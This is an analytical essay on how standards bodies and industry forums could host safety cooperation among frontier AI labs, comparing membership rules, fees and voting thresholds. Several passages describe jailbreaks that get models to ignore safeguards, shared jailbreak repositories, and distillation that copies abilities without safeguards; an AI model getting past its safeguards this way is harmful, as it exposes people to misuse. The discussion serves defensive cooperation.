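# Standards-body governance and safety cooperation among frontier AI labs: what each model offers and where it falls short

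## The kinds of standards body and what rival AI labs need from one

A technical standard is a written rule or specification that many organisations agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the way a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network. Electropedia (2013), the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reproduces the official definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it does not have to be unanimous. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but governments often write standards into regulations and purchasing contracts, which leaves suppliers little choice.

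Standards bodies matter to AI safety because competitors have used them for decades to cooperate while remaining competitors. The frontier labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, could usefully tell each other which models can help someone build a biological weapon, which tricks defeat the safeguards, and what has recently gone wrong. They also have commercial and legal reasons to keep all of this to themselves. Three of them now plan a standards body modelled on a US financial self-regulator, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Whether labs can share this kind of information through any such body depends on its rules about membership, votes, patents, secrecy and enforcement.

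### Why competitors write standards together

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) divides standards by the incentives of the firms that adopt them. A network standard solves a coordination problem. A telephone that can call every other telephone is worth more than one that can call only its own brand, so once a common protocol exists, each maker wants to follow it and nobody has to enforce it. Firms may still fight over whose design becomes the standard.

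An enforced standard addresses harm that firms do to others, such as pollution. Each firm does best if the others comply and it does not, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation lasts only if some institution rewards compliance and catches firms that cheat. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Firms paid because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators. The standard spread decent practice among average firms but, as Cihon concedes, left the larger environmental problems unsolved.

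Cihon also expected incentives to weaken the further a practice is from an ordinary sale. A customer can demand a certificate for a product, but the internal tests a lab runs on an unreleased model have no buyer to demand one.

### Five kinds of body

A formal standards body works through national delegations. ISO has more than 250 active technical committees. Its members are national standards bodies, and for each committee they choose whether to participate with a vote or to observe and comment without one. A company therefore has no vote at ISO and sends experts through its country's body. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, handles AI. ISO dates it to 2017, and the American National Standards Institute administers it. Its working group leaders come from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and the United States, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

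Companies join a consortium directly rather than through national delegations. A familiar example is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, founded in 1994. Its member organisations, full-time staff and the public develop web standards together, according to W3C's *Who we are*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when their employers pay for their time. Over 7,000 people take part a year. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" without voting, and their drafts, mailing lists, attendance lists and minutes are public. Much of the internet's basic infrastructure runs on IETF standards, but the organisation says it has no power to control or "even patrol" the network.

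An open-source foundation is a non-profit that holds shared code or specifications and the rules for changing them. Competitors may share working software through it. The Linux Foundation, the largest example in AI, hosts several smaller foundations, each with a separate purpose.

Another model is the closed industry forum, in which a few firms in the same position meet privately. The Frontier Model Forum has six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks. Strictly speaking, it is not a standards body. Under the official definition, which Electropedia also carries, a standards body exists to prepare or adopt standards "that are made available to the public", whereas much of what the Forum's members exchange is useful only while it stays private.

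### Where the labs already sit

Frontier labs already have many standards committees they can join. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* listed nine bodies the company takes part in. They include all five kinds of standards body and a consortium run by a government agency.

| Kind of body | On OpenAI's list | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body | SC 42 | Participant |
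| Consortium | Coalition for Secure Artificial Intelligence | Participant |
| Consortium | Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity | Steering committee member |
| Consortium | Fast Identity Online (FIDO) Alliance | Contributor |
| Body of individuals | IETF | Contributor |
| Open-source foundation | Agentic Artificial Intelligence Foundation and Appia Foundation, both at the Linux Foundation | Co-founder |
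| Closed industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | Co-founder |
| Government-led consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Participant |

Only one of these bodies, the Frontier Model Forum, has a central purpose of helping labs exchange confidential safety information. The FIDO Alliance deals with logging in, and the content provenance coalition with labels that show where an image came from. Appia, the newest, will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. The six task groups in NIST's consortium work on AI measurement and evaluation. In 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its scope.

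Cihon found in 2019 that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and that none sat on its British equivalent. Cihon urged the labs to join, arguing that standards could build trust between them. Complete openness about advanced systems might be dangerous, but a lab that publicly commits to a standard shows its rivals something about how it works without sharing the work itself. Cihon called this "partial openness". A modest first agreement on definitions or measurements could support a stronger one later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

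Attendance has become less of a problem, at least for OpenAI. But in Cihon's argument, trust comes mainly from public commitments, which don't get dangerous test questions or working attacks to the people who need them.

### What the labs would share

Proposals for cooperation often include two tasks, sharing dangerous-capability evaluations and sharing incident data. Each task has several parts, which carry very different risks.

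A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattack or autonomous action. By pooling the questions, tasks and answers, labs can avoid each paying the same few specialists to write much the same test. But good questions about weapons, with correct answers, are themselves hazardous, and a test that leaks into training data no longer reliably measures what a model can do. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used their agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, according to the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*.

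Testing methods are easier to share. They include how testers draw out a model's full ability, which tools the model may use and how testers score the result. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to disclose the system under test, its tools and surrounding software, the techniques and resources behind the result, and the checks on its validity. If labs agree on these methods, their scores are roughly comparable, so the agreement is close to one of Cihon's network standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include an open taxonomy of biological safety evaluations and a scheme of reporting tiers for them. A lab may still hold back its best techniques, since those that draw the most out of a model in a test may do the same in a product.

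Sharing test results is more sensitive. A lab that learns a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold can examine its own model more closely, but the rival that shares this result reveals how capable its unreleased model is and perhaps when it plans to release it.

Giving outsiders access to the model exposes the most. An outsider who can run the tests doesn't have to rely on the lab's claims and may find problems the lab missed. OpenAI credits improvements in its systems to testing by two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. But a competitor with the same access could study the model's weaknesses or use its answers to train a rival model.

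Incident data falls into two categories, harms and near misses. Harms are events in which an AI system contributed to damage. When a lab describes one, other labs can check whether their models would fail in the same way, but the description may become evidence in a lawsuit. Near misses are events that could have caused damage but didn't, as when a monitor stops a dangerous request that the model's own safeguards let through. They give warning before anyone gets hurt, but they are awkward to disclose because nobody outside the lab would otherwise know about them.

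Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A typical one is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Early notice lets other labs repair the same flaw, but if the notice leaks before they finish, attackers learn how to exploit it. The Forum reports that its members have exchanged repositories of jailbreaks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while a defined event triggers reporting, which usually runs from company to authority. Reporting suits serious harms. Near misses and other early signs mostly fall below any sensible reporting threshold, so the Forum would leave them to voluntary exchange. Although this suits the Forum's members,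 who would rather share voluntarily than be required to, the reasoning holds up because a duty to report every anomaly would make the important ones hard to find.

Voluntary exchange of incident records runs into the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose receiving a record benefits a lab by *b* and giving one away harms it by *c*, with *b* larger than *c*. If two labs both share, each gains *b* − *c*. But whatever the other lab does, each avoids *c* by withholding its record, so both withhold and neither benefits. If labs that contribute nothing also receive nothing, withholding still avoids *c* but now forfeits *b*, so sharing becomes the better choice. This works only if someone can tell which labs are withholding records.

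### Six requirements for a host

A host is the organisation whose rules labs follow when they share evaluations or incident data. Because of what they would be sharing, it has to meet six requirements.

A standards body needs *reach*, meaning that the labs that matter must take part. A warning about a jailbreak doesn't help a lab that never receives it, and an attacker can move to that lab's model. The Forum's six members don't include several developers of advanced models, and it plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership.

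It needs *secrecy*, because test questions and working attacks are dangerous in the wrong hands. The Forum describes some of its material as too sensitive to publish. The IETF's open mailing lists would work well for agreeing on the format of incident reports, but very badly for filing them.

Secrecy rules keep shared material from outsiders, but the recipients are competitors, so labs also need *use limits*, which restrict what a recipient may do with what it learns. The Forum's agreement has nine categories of covered use, or permitted purposes, all tied to safety or security. For instance, a lab may use shared information to create training data that closes a known safety gap. Safety uses will sometimes be hard to separate from commercial ones, since data that makes a model safer can also make it a better product.

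*Legal cover* is protection from the legal risks of sharing information. Competitors who discuss unreleased products can draw antitrust suspicion, and litigants or regulators can use a company's frank account of a failure against it. The Forum's brief warns that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties.

*Speed* matters most for vulnerabilities, where a warning may be worth little after a few days. At ISO, the vote by national bodies on whether to begin a new standard takes three months. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that committees typically revise a finished standard every five years. That pace is tolerable for terminology but far too slow for a live attack. The same paper rates possible groupings of countries for AI standards. It rates a small like-minded group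 high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and SC 42's global membership the reverse. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a host will often give up speed to gain wider reach.

The last requirement is *independent verification* by someone other than the labs, who must be able to check that members contribute honestly and respect the use limits. Otherwise a lab could take everything and give only trivia. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the practical details of the Forum's agreement "unclear". The Forum has since named the kinds of material its members exchange and reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but its published accounts do not show how much each company contributes. An outside checker would have to see some of the secret material, so the labs would need to trust one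 more party.

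## Who may join and who pays

A host's membership rules and fees are the first things that determine whether it reaches the labs that matter. Most standards bodies want as many members as they can get, because a specification becomes more valuable as more firms follow it, but competitors who exchange working jailbreaks want a short list of trusted recipients.

### Countries, companies and individuals

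Only national standards bodies belong to the AI subcommittee SC 42, so a lab's staff must first join the committee that prepares their own country's position. Each country sets its own entry rules and fees, so what a lab pays depends on where it has offices. A lab's foreign rivals have no say in those rules or fees. Chinese developers take part through China's standards body, which has the same voting rights as the American one.

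Members of a consortium sign an agreement and pay a yearly fee, which at W3C depends on the organisation's country, type and revenue. A higher fee does not always bring more votes. At OASIS, which hosts the Coalition for Secure Artificial Intelligence, the membership agreement gives each voting member at most one vote in consortium-wide ballots (OASIS Open, 2023).

The IETF has no members and charges only for meeting registration. The time required is a larger burden than the fee, and a big lab can spare that time more easily than a volunteer can.

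None of these bodies requires applicants to show that they handle dangerous models responsibly, though this hardly matters for writing a web standard or a glossary.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Linux Foundation projects sell membership in tiers. One of them, the Agentic AI Foundation, began in December 2025 and hosts shared software for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. The payments company Block gave it an agent named goose, and OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists all three companies as platinum members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

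Those eight filled the platinum tier, which has no more places. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes these yearly prices:

| Tier | Already in the Linux Foundation | Not yet in it | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, full) | $350,000 | $370,000 | Own seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | Elected seat shared with other gold members |
| Silver, 5,000 or more employees | $75,000 | $95,000 | None guaranteed |
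| Silver, 2,000–4,999 | $40,000 | $55,000 | None guaranteed |
| Silver, 500–1,999 | $20,000 | $35,000 | None guaranteed |
| Silver, 100–499 | $10,000 | $20,000 | None guaranteed |
| Silver, under 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | None guaranteed |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Free | None, and no vote |

The foundation counts the employees of the ultimate parent company, so a large group can't join cheaply through a small subsidiary. For a start-up of 40 people that already belongs to the Linux Foundation, gold membership costs forty times as much as silver. Such prices are normal for the Linux Foundation, whose older project LF AI & Data charges top-tier members $150,000.

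The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho, a contributor to a W3C mailing list, wrote that the Agentic AI Foundation looked like a "pay for access" model. Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their administrators. Both had a point, because staff have to be paid but W3C doesn't sell eight permanent places on its board. The Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee has one representative from each platinum member, but anyone may watch its meetings for free, as Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*.

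The Agentic AI Foundation has grown quickly. It started with 49 members, according to the tier counts in It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase and American Express as gold members. The French developer Mistral AI and the Future of Life Institute joined as silver members. The total reached 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and 305 in October. The new members announced in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) included Ant Group, a Chinese company that releases its own AI models, and the Royal Bank of Canada, both at the gold level. NIST joined as an associate member, which is free.

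An American foundation could admit Huawei, which has been on a US export blacklist since 2019, because the foundation's work is public and US export rules largely exempt published software. Huawei could read the specifications without paying for a membership, and members have access to very little that they could leak.

Rival labs do cooperate at the foundation. In January 2026 it launched MCP Apps, an extension developed jointly by OpenAI and Anthropic that lets outside tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat. Both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, says the neutral governance made this possible. It probably helped, but both companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since developers would rather write an app once than twice. In Cihon's terms, this is a network standard, the kind that firms want to follow anyway.

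### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for checking AI systems, has a smaller and more specialised membership. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June under the Joint Development Foundation, a subsidiary organisation that supplies specification-writing groups with a legal structure and staff. It had 13 initial members:

- Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which supply models, platforms or chip designs
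- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens, which put AI to use in their industries
- Nemko and Naaia, which work on assessment and compliance
- Armilla AI, which insures AI systems

Appia started with three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members and no Chinese members. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were missing, and Anthropic does not appear to have joined since.

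Appia has steering, general and contributor membership tiers, but its website lists no prices. According to the Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain*, general members help to direct the whole programme, while contributors join particular workstreams. Appia describes both tiers as open, but doesn't say the same of the steering tier. The terms of another project at the Joint Development Foundation, Appia's host, require the steering committee to approve new members. If Appia's terms do too, the companies on its steering committee could reject an applicant.

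Only members write Appia's specifications. Appia plans an advisory board of academics, governments and civil society to advise on criteria that companies draft. Some of those companies will earn money from the specifications. Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of a product-testing company, expects them to "directly strengthen" every part of its business, and urges others to join while the criteria "are still taking form". Assessors know better than most people which requirements an outsider can test, but a university group that wanted stricter criteria would have less influence over the text than a firm that sells assessments.

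### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has no price list, and a company cannot join by paying alone. Applicants must meet three criteria, which the Forum's *Membership* set out in detail in 2024 and its later annual report repeats in shorter form.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A lab whose best model trails the leaders by six months therefore passes, while one that trails by two years fails. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art to include more developers.

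The applicant also needs a record of safety work. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations.

Finally, an applicant must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. Members' fees fund the Forum, which does not publish the amounts. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If six members had split the 2025 figure equally, each would have paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over three years. Microsoft could easily afford this, but it could deter a young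 company. The Forum's total revenue is also quite small. By comparison, the Agentic AI Foundation's platinum fees alone come to $2.8 million a year at list price.

Each member has one representative on the board and there are no outside directors, so an applicant's competitors oversee the organisation that decides whether to admit it. Going by their titles, four of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs. The published criteria do not provide for an independent judge of applications or a right of appeal.

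The Frontier Model Forum's founders originally planned more outside involvement. At the Forum's launch in 2023, *Our purpose* promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". A 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board. By September 2026, the Forum had dropped the board from its description of how it is run.

The membership has not widened much either. Only Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders, and Meserole (2026) named the same six members to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not members.

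The Forum has not explained these absences, and some of the companies may never have applied. Capability is probably not the obstacle for all of them, given the 12-month allowance, and the safety criterion might be keeping some out. There is a good argument for that criterion, since a lab that cannot delay a release over a safety problem is poorly suited to protect other labs' secrets, and membership may reward labs that improve. But the labs that fail the test may be the ones that most need a warning about a new attack, so a rule that gives labs a reason to improve can also keep warnings from labs that should have them.

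### Six applicants at five doors

The table below applies the five sets of rules to the same six applicants. An open-weight developer is a company that lets anyone download and run its models. An independent evaluator tests other companies' models and builds none of its own.

| Applicant | SC 42 | W3C | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Experts go through the national body | Joins for a fee | Staff take part as individuals | Gold or silver | Eligible if it meets the safety and funding criteria |
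| Chinese open-weight developer | Experts go through China's body | Joins for a fee | Staff take part as individuals | Gold or silver, like Ant Group | May pass on capability; no Chinese firm is a member |
| Independent evaluator | Experts go through the national body | Joins for a fee | Staff take part as individuals | Silver, or free associate if an approved non-profit | Not eligible; can advise |
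| Government AI institute | Experts go through the national body | Joins for a fee | Staff take part as individuals | Free associate, like NIST | Not eligible; can advise |
| Bank | Experts go through the national body | Joins for a fee | Staff take part as individuals | Gold or silver, like JPMorgan Chase | Almost certainly not eligible |
| Private citizen | Only if a national body sends them | No individual tier; can join public groups | Takes part freely | Cannot join; can watch technical meetings | Not eligible; can comment on some drafts |

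The bank is almost certainly ineligible. The Forum's criterion covers firms that can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a very large bank might claim to qualify by deploying one. But elsewhere on the same page, the Forum says it wants members able to develop *and* deploy them, which is surely what it means.

An evaluator can join every organisation in the table except the one where labs exchange confidential safety information. This makes the evaluator's row the most awkward for safety cooperation, because evaluators are obvious candidates to do independent verification.

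### Why an open door is a problem for hazardous material

A broad membership makes a standard more legitimate, because the people who live with the rules have had a chance to shape them, and it spreads the standard further. But each new member is also another place from which secret files can leak. Suppose every member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given file. With six members, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With 305 members, as in the Agentic AI Foundation, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁵, or about 95%. Real members are not equally careless, but those in the larger group would have to be far more careful on average to bring the risk down to 6%.

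Some members would also be the wrong recipients even if they never leaked anything. A bank has no use for a test question about growing viruses. A Chinese developer might use a list of jailbreaks to protect its own models, but sending it one could cause legal trouble for American labs. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law. In the same testimony, Meserole warned of "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on a rival's answers without permission and gets the abilities without the safeguards. Meserole noted that DeepSeek has been accused of doing this to US models, and labs that believe the accusations will not want DeepSeek as a member.

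Keeping such developers out also means that the Forum's private warnings don't reach them. Meserole told Congress that when someone openly releases a distilled model, attackers can use it without any safeguards. If so, much of the danger comes from companies outside the Forum. Warnings would help an open-weight developer less than they help OpenAI, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but they could still help the developer build a safer next version.

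Closed admission also weakens the Frontier Model Forum's claim to set rules for others. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum published in late 2026, sets out a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is in cyberattacks. If the scale is widely adopted, it will affect security researchers outside the six companies, because a lab may delay fixing a flaw they reported if it receives a low rating. They have until 21 December to send comments, which the Forum will review "in consultation with our members".

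A host can reduce the conflict by separating membership from access. The wider group would agree on definitions and report formats, while a smaller group of vetted people would handle the dangerous files. The Forum already does something like this with biological safety tests. Its reporting scheme separates information for the public, information for trusted expert networks and what should stay private. Outside biosafety experts also attend its working group.

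Much of the expertise is outside the labs. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, used a grant from the AI Safety Fund to write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. The four founding labs and several philanthropies pay for the fund, which the Forum now manages. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the test, so a lab does not have to join the Forum to use it.

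Someone must still decide who counts as trusted under such an arrangement. At the Forum, an organisation that the six companies fund and oversee has that authority, so an evaluator who wants to see the sensitive material depends on the goodwill of the firms it would be checking.

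## How decisions are made: consensus, ballots and board seats

A lab's influence in a standards body depends on how many other members it needs to pass a proposal and how many it needs to block one. Most standards bodies try for consensus first and can vote if that fails. The voting rule matters even when nobody calls a vote, because members who expect to lose one have a reason to compromise beforehand.

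### Consensus and the person who declares it

At the IETF, people who want to solve a problem ask a steering group of about twenty experienced participants to approve a working group. Anyone can then post a proposal, which expires after six months unless its authors revise it. The working group argues about the proposal by email and at three meetings a year, until its chair decides whether there is "rough consensus". The IETF doesn't formally define the phrase, but *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) describes it as the dominant view of the group, with support from well over 51% of active participants. If the chair finds rough consensus, the working group gets a last call for comments. The steering group then reviews the text, asks the whole IETF for comments, deals with any appeals and publishes the result.

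Since nobody counts votes, no fixed number of opponents can block a proposal, and much depends on the chair's judgement. That works reasonably well when a hundred engineers take part and three of them keep objecting. Among six labs, two objectors are a third of the group, and a chair who called the other four "the dominant view" would in effect be applying an undeclared two-thirds rule.

ISO committees also begin with consensus. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, the committee chair judges whether an objection amounts to "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. Objectors can appeal but have no veto. A chair who is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus may settle the matter with a two-thirds vote of the participating countries.

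### The ISO ballot

The draft then goes to every national standards body for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from countries outside the committee, are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted.

Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, all of them vote yes or no, and no other country votes. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, so the draft passes with seven negative votes and fails with eight. The two-thirds test alone would allow ten.

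Votes from outside the committee can make a draft harder to block. If 20 more countries vote yes, there are 50 votes in all, and the quarter test allows 12 negatives. But 11 negative votes from participating members would still block the draft, because only 19 of the 30 would be in favour and the two-thirds test requires 20. Abstentions make blocking easier. If ten of the original 30 abstain and no other country votes, six negative votes are enough.

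Companies have no vote at ISO. In the simplest case, an American lab that wanted to stop a draft would have to persuade its own national body and seven others to oppose it, although a multinational can send experts to several national committees.

Companies vote directly at 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks. When its technical groups cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass under 3GPP's working procedures, so 30 votes against out of 100 would block it.

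### The 2017 vote at W3C

W3C has a more elaborate procedure for objections. According to its account of the process, someone who disagrees with a group's decision can register a formal objection, which W3C's staff try to settle. If they fail, they write a report for the W3C Council, which decides. The Council does not always back the original decision. According to W3C's case list, it overruled an objection about a reference to an ISO standard in a digital credentials specification, but upheld one about marking an old phone vibration specification as obsolete. Members can also appeal some decisions to a vote of the whole membership.

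The best-known appeal concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets browsers work with software that decrypts protected films. Netflix, Microsoft and the film studios wanted it as a standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, feared that companies would use laws against breaking copy protection to threaten people such as security researchers. EFF offered to drop its opposition if members promised not to use the laws that way.

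In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, who then ruled on objections as W3C's Director, approved the specification without any such promise. EFF (2017) appealed, arguing that it was improper to overrule members' objections when nobody had asked the members about the promise. According to Mercier (2017), writing for W3C's staff, more than 5% of the membership supported holding a vote. The members had four weeks to approve or reject the decision. In September, W3C (2017) announced that 108 had voted for it and 57 against, with 20 abstaining.

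The 108 votes in favour were 58.4% of the ballots, or 65.5% excluding abstentions. That was enough at W3C, where a majority decided the appeal, according to InfoQ (2017). The specification would have failed both of ISO's tests, which would have required at least 110 of 165 votes in favour and no more than 41 against. It would also have fallen short of 3GPP's 71% threshold. The members were far from consensus, and the specification became a web standard because W3C used a lower threshold.

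EFF resigned from W3C after the result. Members' votes are confidential by default, and Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) quoted EFF's representative on W3C's advisory committee complaining that W3C had not asked members for permission to disclose their votes. PPC Land reported that new W3C rules, which took effect in August 2025, raised the thresholds for appeal votes with low turnout.

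W3C could withstand the resignation because it had more than 400 members. If one lab left a six-lab safety exchange after a bitter vote, the exchange would lose a sixth of its members and access to everything that lab knew.

### Eight seats and six labs

Linux Foundation projects usually split decisions between a governing board of paying members, which handles strategy and the budget, and a technical committee, which deals with individual projects. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the technical committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals for them. Existing projects, such as MCP, have their own procedures for changing their code and specifications.

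The separation between the board and the technical committee is weaker here than the formal structure suggests, because each of the eight platinum members has a seat on both. A Shopify representative joined the board for the gold members in January 2026, but the technical committee Nalley describes has no gold seat. Nalley gives no voting threshold for the committee. The table shows what the common voting rules would mean for the committee's eight seats if everyone voted, and for a body of six labs.

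| Rule | Eight seats: to pass | Eight seats: to block | Six labs: to pass | Six labs: to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half in favour | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| At least two-thirds in favour | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No more than a quarter against | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Five of the eight platinum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If these five agreed, they could pass any measure by simple majority over the objections of Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need a vote from one of those three.

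With six member labs, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes, so the choice between them makes no difference unless a member abstains or a seventh joins. With seven members, a simple majority is still four votes, but two-thirds is five.

In a group of six labs, it matters a great deal whether a proposal needs four votes or all six. Suppose each lab independently has an 80% chance of supporting a reasonable proposal. All six will support it 26% of the time (0.8⁶), at least five 66% of the time, and at least four 90% of the time. Real labs' votes are not independent, since they get similar legal advice and face similar regulators, but the calculation shows how much giving every lab a veto can reduce what the group gets done.

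A six-member body can also tie, and a board made up only of the six labs has no neutral member to break the deadlock. If every lab were equally likely to vote either way, 31% of votes would end 3–3. Economic theory offers some support for bringing in an outsider to settle ties. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting has some value because the side with the better proposal tends to hold out longer. But they find that a neutral player who breaks deadlocks can do better than either the full war of attrition or an immediate random choice, even without knowing which proposal is best.

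The sensible rule for safety cooperation probably depends on the decision. A lab that has found a new jailbreak should be able to warn the others without a vote. A common format for incident reports could pass with four votes, since a lab that dislikes the format loses little by using it. Admitting a new recipient of everyone's secrets is better suited to unanimity, because a lab that distrusts the newcomer would otherwise stop contributing. Unanimity would be a poor way to choose a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the lab whose model was likely to do badly could veto the test.

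### Why commercial committees are slow

Decision rules also affect how long agreement takes, and the best evidence comes from Simcoe's study of the IETF. Simcoe begins with a model of a committee in which every member has its own proposal and only one can win. A losing member accepts the best proposal on the table if

*v* + *γb* ≥ *βV*

where *v* is what the member gains from the standard even though a rival designed it, and *b* is the concession that the winner offers, perhaps a cheap patent licence. The fraction *γ* is how much of that concession's value reaches the loser, and *βV* is the discounted value of holding out for another round.

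Some delay is useful in this model because proposals improve over time. Members wait too long only when winning brings a private benefit, such as not having to redesign a product, and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

To test the model, Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a business. Simcoe measured how commercial each group was by its "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations. Commercial groups might just have harder technical problems than academic ones, so Simcoe used a second kind of IETF document as a control. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have much less reason to fight over them.

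The average standard took 774 days, against 595 for the control documents, which carried no endorsement. Each extra percentage point in the commercial share added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the controls. That share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an added delay of nearly eight months. Other versions of the comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to bargain with.

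The study assumes that nobody fights over unendorsed documents, which serve as its control group. But authors sometimes moved a contested standard onto that track, which would make the control group look more contentious than it should. Simcoe corrected for this by using words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft to infer what the authors originally intended. The estimated delay grew, so the main result seems, if anything, to understate it.

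A committee of rival labs would consist entirely of commercial participants ("suits"), but multiplying 7.8 days by 100 would not give a reliable forecast of its delay. Delay was concentrated in applications and transport, where new standards conflicted with companies' own products, and was small or absent in routing. By the same reasoning, labs would probably agree fairly quickly on a glossary but fight over the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Keeping the committee small may help less than expected. In Simcoe's model, wasteful delay fades as a committee becomes very large, because each member then has little chance of winning and less to gain by holding out.

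### Three years at ISO, five in Europe

A new ISO standard normally needs a 12-week vote to start the project, at least eight weeks of consultation on a committee draft, the 12-week ballot described above and a six-week final vote. These periods total at least 38 weeks, not counting time for writing and revision. Committees can shorten the first vote to eight weeks and, in easy cases, skip the consultation and the final vote, which reduces the total to 20 weeks. Writing and debate take up most of the rest of a project's time. ISO cancels a project that has not reached the final voting stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months.

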